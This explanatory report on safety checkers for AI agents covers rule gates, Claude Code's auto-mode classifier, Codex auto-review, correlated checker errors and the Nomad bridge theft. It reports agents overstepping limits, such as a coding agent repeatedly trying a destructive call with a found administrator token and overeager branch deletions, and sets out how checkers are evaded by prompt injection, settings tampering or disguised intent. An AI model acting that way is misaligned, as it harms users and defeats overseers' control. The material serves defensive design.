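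Until someone has analyzed an undescribed tool, the checker should assume that the tool can change files and send data anywhere, and should keep it away from private material.

A guard also has to fail closed, meaning that it blocks the output when the check itself fails. Another automated run on the same GitHub change had its threat detection set to warn instead of block. When the detection engine produced no result, the workflow still created its pull request, with a notice that a person had to review it. A pull request can wait for that review, but a public comment would have been visible immediately.

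The list should include every place that the agent's credentials can reach, even outside the company's systems. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under a personal username, so an audit of the company's GitHub organization would have missed them. Scanners that read only text would also miss a customer's details in a screenshot. Companies could have prevented many of these leaks by giving their agents credentials that couldn't create public repositories.

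## How well the checker itself works

Checking every action doesn't help if the checker approves a harmful one, as PostgresAI's Auditor did with one database change. A checker's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both rates are needed to judge how well a checker works.

### Rules over a finite set of actions

Bhattarai and Vu propose the strictest kind of rule-based checker. The model fills in a form instead of ever writing a command. It chooses an action type from a fixed list, and each field accepts only certain values. For a research assistant, the list might include searching, reading a document, storing a note, sending an email, and declassifying data. A fixed program applies the rules to the form. If they allow the action, a trusted adapter translates the form into a real request.

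One of their example rules forbids emailing confidential material unless a separate action has declassified it first. If a document contains hidden instructions to email a private key to an attacker, the gate blocks the email even if the instructions convinced the model.

Their theorem guarantees that a denied action never runs, but not that the rules deny the right actions. Under another of their example rules, an agent whose most recent input came from an untrusted source needs the user's confirmation to read confidential data. Taken literally, the rule stops applying as soon as the agent reads something trusted, even though the attacker's text is still in its context. A gate could implement this rule perfectly, satisfy the theorem and still let the attack through. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since a confidential file mislabeled as public will pass.

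Bhattarai and Vu concede that good rules are hard to write. They compare deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer that in every case. They therefore enforce conservative rules that people have chosen and accept that these will sometimes block legitimate work. They set targets, including false alarms below 5% and a median decision time under 50 milliseconds, but report no test results.

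In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly tried to call a destructive function on a simulated calendar service, although its written instructions required a second operator's confirmation. A fixed gate blocked the agent seven times, including when it used an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. Such attempts were uncommon. The gate denied requests in five of 90 steps, and agents without a gate under neutral instructions crossed the boundary in four of 60 runs.

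### ActGov's records

A rule may need a fact that the form doesn't contain, such as whether an account number came from the user or from a stranger's email. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply such facts but leaves the decision to fixed rules.

Before each tool call, ActGov fills in a set of records about the situation, each with a short list of possible values. Some records come directly from the system, such as whether the task's permissions include this tool. A model fills in the ones that require reading, such as where a piece of data came from, and simple logic combines these into further records. For invoice 118, the records might show that the action sends money, that the agent may use the payment tool, and that the account number came from an untrusted email. A rule could then deny that combination.

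A model also drafts the rules before the system goes into use. Z3, a program that solves logical problems, then looks for a mistake in them. For each security requirement A, it searches for a case where

∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a possible set of records, v is the decision, and P(r, v) means that the rules give decision v for those records. A solution is a case where the rules break the requirement, so the model has to revise the rules. The search can cover every case because the records have finitely many values. When Z3 finds no more solutions, an administrator confirms the rules and ActGov freezes them.

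This proves that the rules meet the stated requirements, but not that the records are true. If hidden text misled the model into recording that the account number came from the user, the rules could allow a theft.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks in which agents must follow some outside instructions and ignore others. They also tried the rules developed for each benchmark on the other. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

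| Benchmark | Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Developed for AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Developed for AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Developed for AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Developed for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but few had succeeded without it, and agents completed 12 to 17 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. Rules from a different benchmark blocked most of the work. That is a safe way to fail, but a company whose agents keep getting new tools would have to keep developing new rules. With this model, Progent, another rule-based system, completed 81.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, more than ActGov did, and let through 0.8% of attacks. It completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn.

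### Claude Code's auto mode

Fixed rules are a poor way to judge what a user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete some of them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule that lets this user delete branches would allow the agent to delete both the local and the shared copies.

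Since March 2026, Claude Code has offered auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Read-only tools and edits to files in the project folder usually skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because such a rule would let almost any action skip the classifier.

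The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again in the second stage and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for its proposal, and hidden text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also found that including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

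The classifier can't verify a fact that appeared only in a tool's result. If an agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command gives the folder's path only as a variable whose value came from earlier output. The agent can retry with the full path written out.

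Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The 17% figure comes from nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

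In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which the classifier took as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Models are useful as checkers because they can interpret what a user meant, but most of these misses came from misinterpreting it.

After a block, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These limits matter because the classifier may wrongly allow a later attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Repeated versions of one action probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure should be lower. When nobody is available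 to answer, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent may continue working, whereas an earlier version ended the run.

### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, and a reviewer, itself a Codex agent, judges only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval.

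Tests on harmful actions are more informative about the reviewer than its 99% approval rate, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data, the refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, though they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

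The reviewer gets more evidence than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check where a job number came from. But the tool results may contain an attacker's text, so hidden instructions can reach the reviewer more directly.

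When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to work around the refusal to get the same result. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect this type of system to give firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

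### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and small-team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision by comparing the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous actually ran, but the company recorded whether the tester approved the command.

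The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

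This is good evidence that people who answer a long series of prompts stop reading them. It is weaker evidence of how well a careful engineer would do, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the comparison includes no false alarm rate for either side. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the classifier is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

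Usage figures also suggest that, without a classifier, many Claude Code users would have very little checking. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. But almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and these rules are often broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

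Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may do different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

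People seem to pay more attention when the question is broader and comes up less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

A checker can also reduce fatigue by asking users only for the permissions that are missing. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent book flights for two passengers, with a $100 limit for the second. If that fare rises to $120, a simple checker would refuse the booking or ask the user to approve everything again. The paper's system records which permissions depend on which facts, so it keeps the first passenger's booking approved and asks only whether to raise the second passenger's limit. In tests with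 three models on airline and retail tasks, the system made the agents' actions safer and raised their success rate.

### Persuasion and intent

The main argument for fixed rules is that persuasive text doesn't change their result. A rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts blocks them however urgent the invoice sounds, and people can test it thoroughly. Bhattarai and Vu extend their argument about prompt injection to checker models. If a checker reads the attacker's text along with everything else, some version of that text may mislead it. Claude Code closes the most direct route by removing tool results from what its classifier reads. But the classifier still reads tool calls written by the agent, so an attacker who controls the agent can influence their wording.

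The argument for using models as checkers is that the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. Sending code to a repository may be routine or may leak a company's secrets. A rule can distinguish the two only if somebody anticipated the difference and supplied the facts the rule needs. Otherwise it must allow some harmful actions or block useful ones. For example, Li's language-model judge missed some attacks that ShellPlan stopped, but it let agents complete more harmless tasks.

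A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some evidence of how easily attackers can mislead these systems. The testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several models. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the classifier works. The Codex results are better evidence about its reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with auto-review, so the reviewer and sandbox together cut the success rate by about two-thirds. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

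Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that could get past both a model-based check and a rule-based one. A software package comes with instructions for the agent to run a second package before the tests, supposedly to download some files. The second package is malicious, but the command that runs it looks like a normal part of the user's task. Willison would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

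Rules work better when people can describe the harmful action in advance, while models are more useful when the answer depends on what the user meant. A designer can use both, provided the model can't overrule a prohibition. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, before the classifier considers the action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to block recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it. At the health technology company Garner Health, a manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks every call by hand.

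Anthropic also has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. These are less firm than ordinary deny rules because they work only if the classifier recognizes the action as forbidden.

### What a second checker adds

An obvious way to reduce misses is to require approval from two checkers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a share p of harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

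p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With a miss rate of 17%, p² is 0.0289 and p(1 − p) is 0.1411, which gives:

| Correlation | Both checkers miss | Out of 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.9% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 99 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 17% | 170 |

A second checker that fails whenever the first does adds cost and delay without stopping any more harmful actions. Even at a correlation of 0.5 between the checkers' failures, more than three times as many harmful actions get through as with independent checkers.

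Models' mistakes are often strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. If the errors of checkers that each miss 17% of harmful actions were correlated to the same degree, two copies of one model would both miss about 16% of harmful actions, and two different models would both miss about 11%. These figures are only a rough guide because the study tested small models on a different kind of task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

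A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Requiring every checker to approve an action prevents the majority from outvoting a checker that objects, but each added checker brings its own false alarms.

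In Anthropic's experiment, a model and people similarly tended to miss the same dangerous commands. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. Adding a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

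Independence between a checker and an agent, or between two checkers, has four parts:

- **A separate process**, so that the agent can't alter the checker or read its memory.
- **Separate credentials**, so that the agent can't carry out the action without the checker.
- **Separate evidence**, so that one false document doesn't mislead both.
- **Ideally a different model**, so that they are less likely to share the same blind spots.

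Auto mode meets these conditions only partly. The classifier is a separate request to a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5 regardless of which model the agent uses. In some configurations, including sessions on Sonnet 4.6, the agent and the classifier run on the same model. Approved commands run on the user's machine unless the user has set up isolation, so a script that the classifier approves by mistake may read credentials there and use them without another check.

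An agent that asks a second agent to review its work may get even less independence, partly because the first agent usually writes the second one's instructions and can pass on its own mistaken assumptions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classifies the claim that a subagent provides "an independent second opinion" as true only under a condition that most readers are unlikely to have met.

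Checkers are somewhat less likely to make the same mistake when each gets the problem in a different form. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into precise logical statements. When two translations in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

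Giving the checker different evidence could help much more than using a different model. A second model, even one from another company, will probably also miss the forgery if it reads the same forged invoice, but a simple check against the supplier records would catch it. Bybit's signers lacked such separate evidence.

### Protecting the checker's settings

An agent that can't persuade its checker might still be able to change what the checker does. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) demonstrates this with a policy file from a public software repository. The file required one human approval for high-risk actions. After an approval, the researchers changed the required number of approvals from one to zero. The project's own software then required no approvals, but a check that compared only the approved workflow file found nothing wrong because that file hadn't changed. The remedy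 is to record the approved file together with all the files it depends on and to refuse the action if any of them changes.

Claude Code has several defenses against this kind of tampering. It doesn't automatically approve changes to its own settings or to certain files that other programs run, except in modes that bypass permissions. A project's settings can't turn on auto mode, so opening a stranger's repository can't switch the user to a weaker check. The classifier also blocks the agent's attempts to operate Claude Code's interface through simulated keystrokes or to edit the session record.

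In auto mode, the classifier itself decides whether the agent may change the protected settings. A mistaken approval could weaken every later check. Claude Code has a restricted mode in which the classifier can't approve such changes, which is safer for unattended work.

The classifier's inputs need similar protection. It reads the user's messages, the tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. CLAUDE.md isn't on Anthropic's list of protected files. If the agent edited it and the new version reached the classifier, the classifier would be judging the agent's actions partly on evidence the agent had written.

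If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier treats this as a prohibition. It rereads the conversation at every check, so the prohibition can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### The Nomad theft

A checker must also refuse when it can't reach a decision. The theft from Nomad in August 2022 shows what can happen when a missing proof counts as a valid one. Nomad ran a bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. A user deposited assets on one blockchain with a message specifying where the equivalent should go. The bridge locked the deposit and issued tokens of equal value on the other.

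Before paying out, the bridge was supposed to confirm that someone had proved the message genuine. It looked up the proof recorded for the message and checked whether that proof was on a list of accepted values. The lookup returned zero for any message without a proof, and an update had mistakenly put zero on the accepted list. As a result, the check still ran every time but approved forged withdrawals. After the first thief succeeded, others copied the transaction and substituted their own addresses.

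According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, Nomad introduced the faulty code in June in response to a security audit and didn't test it adequately. Thieves began exploiting it on August 1 and took almost everything in the bridge, about $186 million. The FTC also alleged that Nomad lacked proper procedures for handling reports of flaws and responding to incidents, and so couldn't stop the theft in time.

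The same mistake is easy to make in an agent's checker. Jing's converter had a similar flaw when it hid a parsing error, and another program might read a missing risk score as zero. A safer design requires explicit approval for the exact action and treats everything else as a refusal, including a timeout, an error or a misformatted answer.

Claude Code follows this rule for individual actions. An action doesn't run if the classifier gives no verdict or an unreadable answer. Claude Code is less strict with a subagent's results. If their final review can't take place, it still passes them to the main agent, with a warning that they are unreviewed. The classifier has already checked each of the subagent's actions, which reduces the risk, but the main agent has to take the warning seriously.

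When a checker fails closed, an outage in it also stops legitimate work. If the supplier records are unavailable, invoice 118 has to wait, and someone under pressure may look for a way to turn the check off. The company therefore needs an emergency procedure that the agent can't use. It should also test the checker by removing each piece of evidence in turn and checking that the payment doesn't go through. Testing Nomad's update with a message that had no proof would have exposed the flaw.
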